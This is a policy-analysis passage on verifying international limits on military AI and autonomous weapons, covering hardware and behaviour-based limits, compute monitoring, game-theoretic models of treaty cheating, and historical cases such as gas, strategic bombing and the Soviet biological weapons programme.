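States can avoid the software problem by limiting a weapon's size, weight, endurance, payload or type of warhead, which are all easier to observe than code and harder to change. They could still put any software they liked in the weapons the limit allowed. Scharre and Lamberth compare this to Cold War treaties that limited or banned whole classes of missiles. The governments worried mainly about nuclear warheads, but a treaty covering only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to verify.

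Suppose a group of states fears swarms of small drones that hunt soldiers without human control. Because they can't check a ban on only the autonomous ones, they ban all armed drones below a certain weight, including those that a person steers. An inspector who finds a small drone with an explosive charge then doesn't need to examine its software. A state also couldn't turn a permitted unarmed drone into a banned one through a software update alone, since it would have to add a warhead. If a state used the banned drones in battle, the wreckage of a single one would be evidence of a violation.

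The ban would be easiest to check on purpose-built military aircraft. Altmann lists bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points under the wings as signs that an uncrewed aircraft can carry weapons. Inspectors could look for these at bases, and observers could watch military exercises. But a small civilian drone may show none of these signs until a soldier attaches a grenade to it. A state could store unarmed drones and explosives separately and combine them within days. Under the ban, inspectors would not need to tell autonomous drones from piloted ones, but they would still have to tell military drones from civilian ones, the difficulty that put drones in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

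Lueck argues that limiting autonomy in one type of vehicle would merely lead states to transfer the software to another. If a ban covered autonomous drones up to 25 kilograms, a state could build a 26-kilogram drone or put the software in a boat.

In return for this partial assurance, the states would give up weapons that few of them had objected to. Small piloted drones are cheap and accurate, and they can wear down an enemy's air defences even when most of them get shot down. Kallenborn (2025) reports in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that Russia and Ukraine have both built and fielded more than a million drones. Armies without them might fire more artillery, which could be worse for civilians near the target. Giving them up would also be harder for a poorer country, which may have few other ways to hit a tank from a distance, than for a neighbour with a large air force and plenty of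 guided missiles.

Altmann would prefer to ban all armed uncrewed vehicles because this would be best for both security and verification. But around 40 countries already had armed uncrewed aircraft in 2024, and Altmann concluded that they would not give them up soon. Altmann hoped that states could still ban autonomous weapons because their forces did not yet depend on them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that autonomous drones have already killed soldiers in Ukraine, so that opportunity has narrowed.

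Limiting a physical feature, such as wingspan or payload, instead of the AI itself works only when the AI comes with a recognisable object. This could help with autonomous weapons, but not with programs that recommend targets, analyse photographs or break into networks, because they have no such features to measure.

### Rules on observable behaviour

States could also regulate what a system does rather than how it works. Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules for how autonomous naval vessels should behave near other ships. For instance, two navies might agree that an uncrewed vessel must stay 500 metres from any crewed warship and turn away when hailed. A captain could check this by radar, and neither navy would have to show the other its software. States might also agree on signals that an armed autonomous system must give before using force, so that a misunderstanding in a crisis is less likely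 to start a fight.

Such rules don't need an inspection body, and many arms control rules lack one. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the regulated weapons had no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann write that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, even though these bans contain no compliance measures.

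Observation shows only how a system has behaved so far. A vessel might keep its distance from warships for three years, then approach one at high speed after an update. Rules on behaviour also can't cover systems that outsiders can't watch at work. Scharre and Lamberth give nuclear command and control as an example, and the same is true of most intelligence analysis and target recommendation. Victims of a cyber operation may notice the damage, but they can't tell from it whether a person directed each step.

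A rule that a person must approve every attack falls somewhere in between. Outsiders can see the attack but have to infer the approval. Kallenborn proposes several clues:

- Reaction time. A drone that responds far faster than a person could may be choosing targets itself.
- Numbers. Hundreds of drones that adapt together to events probably don't each have an operator.
- Wreckage. A downed drone may contain flight logs and video. If it has no way to receive commands, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously.

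All of these clues can mislead. Drones that follow pre-programmed GPS routes can also fly in large numbers without individual pilots, though few people object to that kind of autonomy. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. A state could also programme a delay of a few seconds into an autonomous drone to make it look as if a person were controlling it. The state would lose some of the advantage of speed but still need fewer operators.

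Kallenborn seems too confident in treating the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous. Kallenborn also mentions that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home, and Lueck describes an air-combat program that ran on a $35 computer and impressed an experienced US Air Force colonel in simulations.

Gubrud and Altmann are more hopeful about catching a state before it fights. They argue that militarily powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing in autonomous mode, which a state would struggle to hide. This is plausible for a swarm that can attack warships, but it offers less help with a simple drone that flies to a field and attacks whatever moves.

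### Monitoring chips and computing sites

The largest AI models leave physical traces, since training one can take thousands of specialised chips running for months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, treats power use, heat and network traffic as clues to what a data centre is doing. It would also allow limits on how fast chips exchange data, so that inspectors could tell whether a data centre is running existing models or training new ones.

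*Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that inspectors would have to confirm both that states use their declared computing power as they claim and that they have no undeclared computing power. The second job may be harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors should track the chips themselves rather than rely on finding secret data centres.

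Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that would store hashes of all data entering or leaving a known data centre. An auditor could later ask the owner to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the auditor. The gateway would not prevent a secret calculation, but it would make it hard to get the results out unnoticed. The site would need physical monitoring to make sure no cable bypasses the gateway, and the design does not deal with hidden sites. Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

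*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling computing power, and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. The table shows how mature some of the main mechanisms are.

| Mechanism | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising AI training from power use and other signals | Classifiers with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings | Systematic tests against people trying to evade them |
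| Visits to data centres | Usable now | Continuous coverage |
| Checking a chip's location from signal delays | Feasible soon with software | Strong protection against tampering |
| Counting calculations on the chip | Performance counters built for debugging | A tamper-resistant prototype; perhaps 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more to spread |
| Proof of how a company trained a model | Early protocols | Secure and efficient versions |
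| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | A concept | Any prototype |

Even mature versions of these tools would miss a small targeting model on a drone. Such a model may need so little computing power that an army can train it on ordinary machines without any unusual power use that others could notice. The army might also adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the original, according to Ansari. Technicians can then copy the finished model to any number of drones, where it runs on a small onboard computer without contacting a data centre. Lueck's example shows that a capable program can run on a $35 computer, although training it may have taken more hardware.

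Lowering the threshold for monitoring would not solve this. Ansari cites research that found a threshold low enough to stop attacks from miniature AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects. Inspectors would be checking university laboratories and small companies worldwide, and most of what they found would have nothing to do with weapons.

Larger projects may also escape detection. Ansari describes a calculation in which a developer splits the training of BLOOM, a large language model, into 58 parts, each small enough to avoid attention. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, though it is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones.

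Monitoring computing power is most relevant to military uses that need very large models, which could include some cyber operations, intelligence analysis and decision support. Even there, inspectors can't tell from the amount of computing what it is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors could confidentially test declared models for forbidden properties, but many of the necessary technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

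The same paper predicts that whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work will be available soonest, because they need little new technology. It discusses them as checks on large-scale computing, but people can reveal small projects too. An engineer who knows that a drone contains a hidden autonomous mode can report it even if the model fits on a memory card. Gubrud and Altmann propose that states make such reporting a legal duty for soldiers and citizens. These methods work less well when the people who know the secret are few or loyal, and a small model may need only a few people.

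## What a state gains by breaking a limit

In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but that was still much better than letting Russia build alone. The memorandum therefore recommended building. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

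States considering a limit on military AI face the same four outcomes. No method of checking would catch every violation, so whether the limit holds also depends on how each state ranks those outcomes and how much it could gain by cheating.

### Three situations that can look alike

Suppose two neighbours, A and B, are considering a ban on drones that choose their own targets. Each cell in the tables below gives A's ranking of the outcome, then B's, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

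In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to be the only one with the drones, but would rather neither state had them than both.

| | B keeps the ban | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the ban** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A breaks it** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If state B keeps the ban, state A gets its first choice by breaking it, because only A then has the drones. If B breaks the ban, A breaks it too to avoid its last choice, which is being the only one without them. The same is true for B, so both build the drones and end up with their third choice, although both would prefer their second, in which neither builds them. This is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story that Oye (1985) retells in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both get longer sentences than if they had stayed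 silent.

A stag hunt differs only in that each state's first choice is for nobody to have the drones. Two governments might prefer this if both thought the drones were likely to kill their own troops or start a war by accident.

| | B keeps the ban | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the ban** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A breaks it** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, but may chase a passing rabbit for fear that someone else will. Jervis explains how the hunt can fail even though everyone wants the same thing. A hunter may doubt that the others understand the plan, or suspect that one of them is unreliable, and voicing either doubt makes the others more likely to leave. States also worry that a hostile government may replace a friendly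 one.

In deadlock, at least one side prefers unrestricted use by all to a limit on all. Suppose A has a strong drone industry but too few soldiers, so it expects to do better in a war where both sides use self-directed drones than in one where neither does. B has the same preferences as in the prisoner's dilemma.

| | B keeps the ban | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the ban** | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |
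| **A breaks it** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |

Inspections can't help here, because A would still rather that both had the drones even if B could prove that it was complying. A coordination barrier can therefore exist in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but not in deadlock, where the states have no common interest that verification could protect. B might still win A's agreement by offering something unrelated, such as a trade concession, but that would change A's ranking of the outcomes.

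All three situations can end with both states building drones and blaming each other. Oye advises researchers who see a conflict to suspect deadlock before asking why the states failed to act on a shared interest. This is good advice for military AI, because a government that wants a weapon may find it easier to complain about verification than to admit wanting the weapon. A useful question is whether the government would sign if it were certain that everyone else would comply.

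The other two situations need different remedies. In a stag hunt, reassuring each other may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by cheating even if it trusts its rival completely, so cheating has to leave it worse off later. That is possible if the two states expect to keep dealing with each other, since either can respond to a violation by ending its own restraint. Jervis also suggests breaking a large bargain into small ones. A and B could first keep self-directed drones out of a strip along their border, and extend the ban only if both complied. Neither would lose much if the other cheated at the first step.

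### Attack and defence

A state's fear of being the only one to comply depends on what other states could do to it with the weapon. Many of the things states do to protect themselves make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Jervis argues that the problem eases when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If both conditions hold, peaceful states can arm without alarming each other. If neither holds, Jervis calls the situation "doubly dangerous", because even a state that only wants to keep what it has must buy the same weapons as an aggressor and may be safest if it attacks first.

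Jervis describes two ways attack can have an advantage over defence. In the first, a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, so both will probably build offensive forces and an arms race is likely. In the second, the side that strikes first does much better with the forces it already has, so a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

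A purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out of a state's territory but can't enter the enemy's. Forts and fixed guns come close to this, as did Russia's wide railway gauge, which complicated supply for any army that crossed the border, including Russia's own. Weapons that move are harder to classify. In 1973, Egypt covered its attack on Israel with anti-aircraft missiles, which seem defensive because they are used only when the other side's planes come. German tanks broke through the French lines in 1940, but French tanks could have cut them off if they had been properly concentrated. Jervis says that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

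Diplomats argued about the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons at the disarmament conferences between the world wars. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that practical people could still recognise the clear cases, even if the boundary was blurred. Most of the states there agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

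When states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, peaceful states can recognise each other, get some warning if one of them starts buying offensive weapons, and ban those weapons while keeping the rest. With AI, states would usually have to judge by the equipment that carries it. An automatic gun that protects a warship from missiles can't seize territory, while a self-directed drone with a range of ten kilometres could defend a trench or clear the way for an assault on one. The same target-recognition software might run in both. States could therefore agree more easily to exempt weapons fixed in place than "defensive" software.

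The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons is less useful for predicting what states will sign. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examined records of the arms talks between the world wars and found little evidence that the distinction explained why the powers limited some weapons and not others. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive. States can also have good reason to limit defensive weapons, because doing so saves money.

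### A model of the temptation to cheat

Two states in an arms race could usually divide whatever they are arguing about in the same way without paying for the weapons. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely agree to do that, and answer with a model of repeated bargaining between A, which monitors, and B, which might arm.

In each round, A offers B a share of the issues in dispute or takes a costly action against it, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up. If B accepts the offer, it can then invest secretly in a weapon. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns that B is armed. If it fails, B can try again, but A may discover the attempt. Under an arms control deal, B promises not to invest and A makes more generous offers in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends.

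They first consider a deal without inspections, where A relies on its own satellites and spies. Such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols mean:

- δ (delta), between 0 and 1: how much the states value the next round compared with this one.
- λ (lambda): the chance that one round of secret investment produces the weapon.
- τ (tau): the chance that A detects a round of investment that has not yet succeeded.
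- S: the surplus, which is what the two sides together save by having a deal instead of arming or fighting. It is also the most that A can offer B as a reward for complying.
- k: what one round of investment costs B.
- W: what B can expect to get in a conflict once it has the weapon.
- V: what B can expect if it loses the deal and has no weapon.

The right side is B's temptation, which is the expected gain from a round of cheating minus its cost. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating. B loses the reward if the investment succeeds, because success is public, or if the investment fails but A detects it. The deal holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the temptation.

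To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose everything in dispute is worth 1 each round, δ = 0.95, S = 2, k = 0.1 and W − V = 6. If λ is 0.1, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.47. The left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ, so τ must be at least about 0.16 for the condition to hold. The table repeats the calculation for faster weapons programmes.

| Chance that a round of cheating produces the weapon (λ) | Temptation | Detection chance needed each round (τ) |
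|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | about 16% |
| 30% | 1.61 | about 78% |
| 40% | 2.18 | none is high enough |

In the last row, B's expected loss is only 1.9 even if A is certain to detect the cheating. B has such a good chance of getting the weapon before A can respond that it cheats anyway.

These figures are illustrative. In a full solution, S and V would change as well, because each side's prospects without a deal depend partly on how fast B could arm. Coe and Vaynman assume that λ is small because they take each round to be short enough for A to react quickly. Under that assumption, they find that if monitoring revealed no other secrets, some level of imperfect monitoring would always support a deal, however valuable the weapon. The 40 percent row breaks their assumption to show what happens when a state can arm faster than its rival can respond.

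Breakout speed, or how quickly a state gains a usable military advantage after abandoning a limit, matters as much as the chance of detection. The battleship treaties of the 1920s needed no inspectors partly because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear about a new one "from one source or another" long before it was finished. A state that already owned ten thousand piloted drones and had tested software to operate them without pilots might convert them all in a night. Its rival would have to find the software beforehand, because evidence found the next morning would come too late to prevent the advantage.

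States could also try to slow a breakout, for example by banning tests of the software in flight or requiring drones to have hardware that engineers would need weeks to replace. They could also reduce what a state gains by breaking the limit. In the example with λ at 30 percent, halving W − V from 6 to 3 cuts the necessary detection rate from 78 percent to about 14 percent. In Coe and Vaynman's example of a country skilled in nuclear technology, a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads change the balance of power much less when the country already has a hundred. By the same reasoning, a cap on self-directed drones could be more robust than a complete ban, although inspectors would also have to tell permitted drones from prohibited ones.

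Two simplifications make a deal to limit AI look easier in the model than it should. The model leaves out false alarms, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent ones would make a deal harder, because a state that complied could still be punished. They also assume that a state will reveal a new weapon to bargain with it, but a state whose drones have a hidden autonomous mode might prefer not to reveal it until a war.

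### When inspections create another danger

If A can't check B's compliance with satellites and spies, B can let inspectors in, but the inspectors may learn things that would help A in a war. If A needs more access than B can safely give, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and it underlies the disclosure constraint in the four-zone table. They expect it to be worst where the forbidden weapon shares its sites with other secrets.

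Iraq is their starkest example. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme from United Nations inspectors, who learned of them only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. During this period, the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow the regime, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide serious weapons work, and the office ordered to conceal the weapons also provided his bodyguards. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Many American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

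Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam would have let inspectors go anywhere if their visits had posed no danger to the regime, and that there would then have been no war. The evidence for the trade-off is strong, but this conclusion goes too far, because they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Permanent inspections would have prevented the restart.

Inspections can also expose weakness. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty referred to the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little the guarantee was worth.

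A CIA estimate described the same trade-off as early as 1951. During the Cold War, the United States usually asked for more access than the Soviet Union would grant. But Coe and Vaynman cite evidence in their appendix that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted at home, because they were confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. The SALT negotiators avoided the problem of access by limiting silos and submarines, because American satellites could reliably count launchers but not the missiles themselves.

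The trade-off became milder during the INF negotiations. In the first round, in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit American factories working on stealth aircraft and radar. They nicknamed the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviet Union inspect a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA advised giving up inspections altogether. In the second round, the United States asked for access to a single Soviet missile factory, where a sensor would pick out the banned missiles.

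Soviet leaders were changing their minds too. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about inspections of forces in Europe, the head of the General Staff, Akhromeev, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions there were. The political leaders outvoted him because they had concluded that inspections might embarrass the army but would hardly affect the balance of power. The two countries signed the treaty the next year. The design of the inspections and the Soviet view of which secrets mattered had changed since the first round, while both sides' armies had stayed much the same.

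### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The worst known case of secret defection from a treaty is the Soviet biological weapons programme. Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site checks and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it became the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme any nation has undertaken.

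The Soviet biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight could start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. This gave the Soviet Union a way to arm quickly without keeping a large stockpile that others might have found.

The benefit to the country as a whole is harder to see. The Soviet Union already had a huge nuclear arsenal. Its biological weapons were sprays and small bombs for aircraft that could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States, so the likely targets were Europe and China. Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff and officials in charge of military industry. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons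 Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds that Soviet biology had fallen behind and that biologists appealed to the military in order to bring genetic engineering into the country.

This is hard to explain with any model that treats a state as a single decision-maker. American officials saw little reason for Moscow to cheat, and they may have been right on the military merits, but parts of the Soviet state had their own reasons to cheat. Similarly, a defence ministry or a software company could gain a lot from a forbidden AI programme that did little for its country's security.

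Western governments suspected the Soviet programme long before they had proof of it. In April 1979 airborne spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that the authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Clear evidence came in October 1989, when the director of a major weapons laboratory defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied that it existed. Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992 under American pressure, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

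Detection therefore failed to stop the cheating for at least two years. In the model, A ends the deal when it catches B, and B loses its reward. But the United States had abolished its own biological weapons and did not want them back, so it could not threaten the Soviet Union with rebuilding them. The discovery did not lead to a stronger treaty either. In 1991 the United States opposed tougher monitoring, primarily to protect the secrets of its biological defence programme, according to a history of the Soviet programme that Coe and Vaynman quote.

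### What changes the gain in military AI

Speed is the most obvious advantage. A weapon that fires without waiting for approval can beat one whose operator needs ten seconds to decide. A state that kept to a rule requiring approval might lose every close encounter with a rival that had secretly dropped the rule. But the rival could win those encounters and still lose the war, and some of its advantage disappears if the complying state can switch off its own approval step as soon as it realises the rival has done so.

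AI also lets an army fly more drones than it has pilots, because it can copy the software onto any number of drones at almost no cost. This would tempt a state with many factories and few recruits. But the state would still need the drones, batteries and explosives. Building these in large numbers takes time, and other states may notice. A state that had already built a large piloted fleet under the limit would have much less to build.

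The gain is greatest when the first user can prevent the other side from responding. Suppose AI let one side find most of its enemy's missile launchers within an hour and destroy them before they moved. Each side would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if it wanted peace. Jervis adds that when states expect short wars, they keep more weapons ready and react sooner to ambiguous signs, because the war may be over before their factories can make more weapons. A state that expects to lose in a week cannot safely wait for proof that its rival has cheated.

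Governments can badly misjudge what they would gain by breaking a limit. Before 1914, most European leaders expected attack to succeed quickly, but trenches and machine guns produced years of deadlock. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones on a huge scale without either winning quickly. Surprise may also work only once, because the enemy will move its launchers differently or learn to deceive the software. Still, the mistaken belief in 1914 was enough to push governments towards war, and a state may likewise break a limit on AI because it expects a decisive advantage, even if it is wrong.

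A state gains less by breaking a limit if its rivals can quickly copy what it builds. If B can copy A's system in a month, A keeps its lead for only a month. B also risks less by complying, since it can wait to see what A does before it decides. In the American debate about the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country was strong enough to survive a temporary Soviet lead. Supporters replied that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Governments could have the same argument about AI. Software is easier to copy than a bomb, but a state also needs suitable data, trained crews and equipment to run it on. If the first attack is decisive, the state that is behind may not have even a month to catch up.

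Fear of reprisal also lowers the gain, as it has with some older weapons. A state has less reason to send self-directed drones against its neighbour's troops if the neighbour will do the same a week later. The threat is weaker if the victim can't prove who attacked or whether a person approved the strike. The threat also depends on the victim being able to respond in kind, so both sides have a reason to keep the forbidden software tested and ready, which lets either break the limit more quickly.

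Finally, the system may not work. A drone trained to recognise tanks in summer may miss them in snow or attack the wrong vehicles, including its own side's. An army that expects such failures has less to gain from secret use and more to gain from a limit on everyone. If both sides are worried enough, a prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to keep the limit if it expects the other to do so. This restraint weakens as the software improves, and a government that is losing a war may accept a failure rate it would have rejected in peacetime. The testing that would make a forbidden system reliable also takes time and may expose the project, so a state cheating in secret may have to use a weapon it doesn't fully trust.

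## Which limits states have kept, and why

When Britain and Germany went to war in September 1939, both had bombers and large stocks of poison gas, and both hoped to keep the war away from their cities. Neither used gas against the other on the battlefield, but they restrained their bombing for less than a year. Since the governments and the war were the same, the difference probably came from the weapons and the kind of limit on each.

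### What makes a limit hold

Scharre and Lamberth explain such differences by asking whether states want a limit (its desirability) and whether they can keep it (its feasibility). Desirability depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible people think it is. People may object to a weapon because it causes more suffering than is needed to disable a soldier, tends to hit civilians, or makes a crisis more dangerous. Military value usually counts for more. Nuclear weapons do far more harm than chemical ones, yet the states that own them refuse to give them up, while almost every state has renounced chemical weapons.

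Feasibility has four parts:

- A clear line. Each side has to know what the other expects of it.
- The ability to comply. A government must be able to make its forces obey the rule, and the rule must suit the way they use the weapon.
- The ability to check on others, with or without inspectors.
- The number of states that have to join. During the Cold War, two superpowers could settle many limits between themselves. Some of these limits collapsed later because of other countries. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty over missiles in North Korea and Iran, and Russia complained that the INF Treaty did not bind China.

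Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, lists traits shared by weapon bans that states both adopted and obeyed, and that list overlaps with this one. The banned weapons tend to cause needless suffering, be indiscriminate, work poorly, or have a substitute that does the same job. The bans tend to be clear and narrow, build on earlier rules, and have the support of public campaigns and enough states. Most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and had no substitute at the time.

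Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, concentrates on the weapon itself: how effective and how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether their doctors can treat the wounds it causes, whether it upsets the military and social order, and how notorious it is. The medical criterion helps explain why states readily banned weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, but not ordinary shrapnel.

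All three accounts treat military usefulness as a major obstacle to limits and find that public campaigns can help overcome it. They differ over weapons that threaten the dominant powers. Scharre and Lamberth count that threat as a reason for wanting a limit, whereas Watts finds that limits on such weapons nearly always fail. The medieval church banned the crossbow, which let a commoner kill a knight, but armies adopted it anyway. Both findings can be true, because the threatened states want a limit but face rivals that want the weapon.

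Watts also finds that states accept rules on how to use a widely deployed weapon more readily than a ban on it. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans survive war better than rules that allow some uses. If both are right, the limits that states accept more readily may be less likely to survive a war.

The three accounts draw their factors from many of the cases they then explain, so their good fit with those cases proves little. Watts also concedes that politics, timing and personalities may matter more than anything about the weapon. Comparing similar cases that ended differently is more informative.

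### Bullets and lasers

At The Hague in 1899, states banned three new weapons: bullets that expand in the body, shells that spread poison gas, and explosives dropped from balloons. States have kept only the ban on expanding bullets.

An expanding bullet makes a wider wound than an ordinary one. Police forces and hunters prefer it because it is more likely to stop its target and less likely to pass through and hit someone behind. Armies gave up little by accepting a rule against it, because an ordinary bullet also disables a soldier. Trabucco, a specialist in military law, cites the rule as an example of how fragile humanitarian law can be when enforcement is weak. Scharre and Lamberth count it as a success because armies generally obey it, although American forces have used expanding bullets in some hostage rescues and counterterrorism operations. The record supports them, but armies gave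 up too little for it to show what they would do under pressure.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has also held. No state had fielded such a weapon when negotiators agreed to the ban. The US Army reportedly had at least ten laser systems in development, but Watts writes that these seem to have been meant mainly for optical sensors. The ban is narrow, so armies can still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Because it defines the weapon by its purpose, permanent blinding, negotiators did not have to predict how lasers would develop.

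Human Rights Watch has urged states to build on the precedent of the blinding laser ban by banning fully autonomous weapons before they spread. Crootof (2015) replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that the group had failed to address crucial differences between the two cases. Armies could do without blinding lasers, but some autonomous weapons already in service react faster than any person can. Of the eight traits Crootof listed, only an active public campaign favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The objection is convincing against a ban on the whole class, but weaker against one as narrow as the laser protocol, because a narrow ban would let armies keep their missile defences.

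### Gas in two world wars

The 1899 ban on gas covered only gas delivered by projectiles. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it towards the French lines. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that it had fired no projectiles. In fact it had already fired gas shells twice, with little effect. Britain released gas a few months later, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead.

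By 1939 the major powers had signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol and stockpiled gas in case an enemy broke it. They knew from experience that gas was unlikely to win a war, because troops with masks could survive it and the enemy would respond in kind. Their restraint was conditional. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and Japan used it against China, which had no gas to retaliate with. Decades later, the Syrian government gassed its own people without fear of reprisal.

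The threat of reprisal, or answering a violation in kind, seems to restrain armies more than the law does. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Treaties still helped because they made clear what each side could expect.

Enemies at war can't easily negotiate the details of a limit, so it helps if the limit is obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a limit a focal point and used gas as an example. Both sides could understand "no gas" without guessing, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about whether armies could use it only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and each side would have had to guess the other's answers. Governments could also keep gas in depots under central control, so a junior officer was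 unlikely to break the limit by mistake.

Watts thinks that chemical weapons never offered enough military advantage to count as effective. Crootof replies that they have proved useful in many situations and that the ban on them is nonetheless among the most successful. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas forces soldiers to wear masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. This supports Crootof's view that the weapons are useful. States seem able to give up a useful weapon if they don't expect it to decide the war.

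### Bombing and submarines

The 1939 limit on bombing had no such obvious line. President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany immediately bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city was defended and therefore a lawful target. Poland could do little in return. Against Britain, which could retaliate, Hitler ordered his air force to attack only military targets, but reserved the right to order "terror attacks" as reprisals.

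In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam, and Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain then began bombing railways, oil plants and factories in Germany, but its aim was so poor that it hit the cities around them. On 24 August several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin, Germany began the Blitz, and both sides went on to attack civilians deliberately.

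Each government believed it was responding to the other's violation, so reprisals took only weeks to destroy a limit that the threat of reprisal had helped sustain for almost a year. A rule against bombing cities is hard to keep when the permitted targets are inside them and crews can't bomb accurately. The people being bombed also couldn't tell whether a city had been hit by accident or on purpose.

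Scharre and Lamberth blame the collapse more on this lack of clarity than on any military benefit of bombing cities. The comparison with gas doesn't fully settle the matter, because Britain had also invested far more in long-range bombers than in gas, and a head of its air force had claimed that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect. The unclear line and the expected value of bombing both made collapse more likely.

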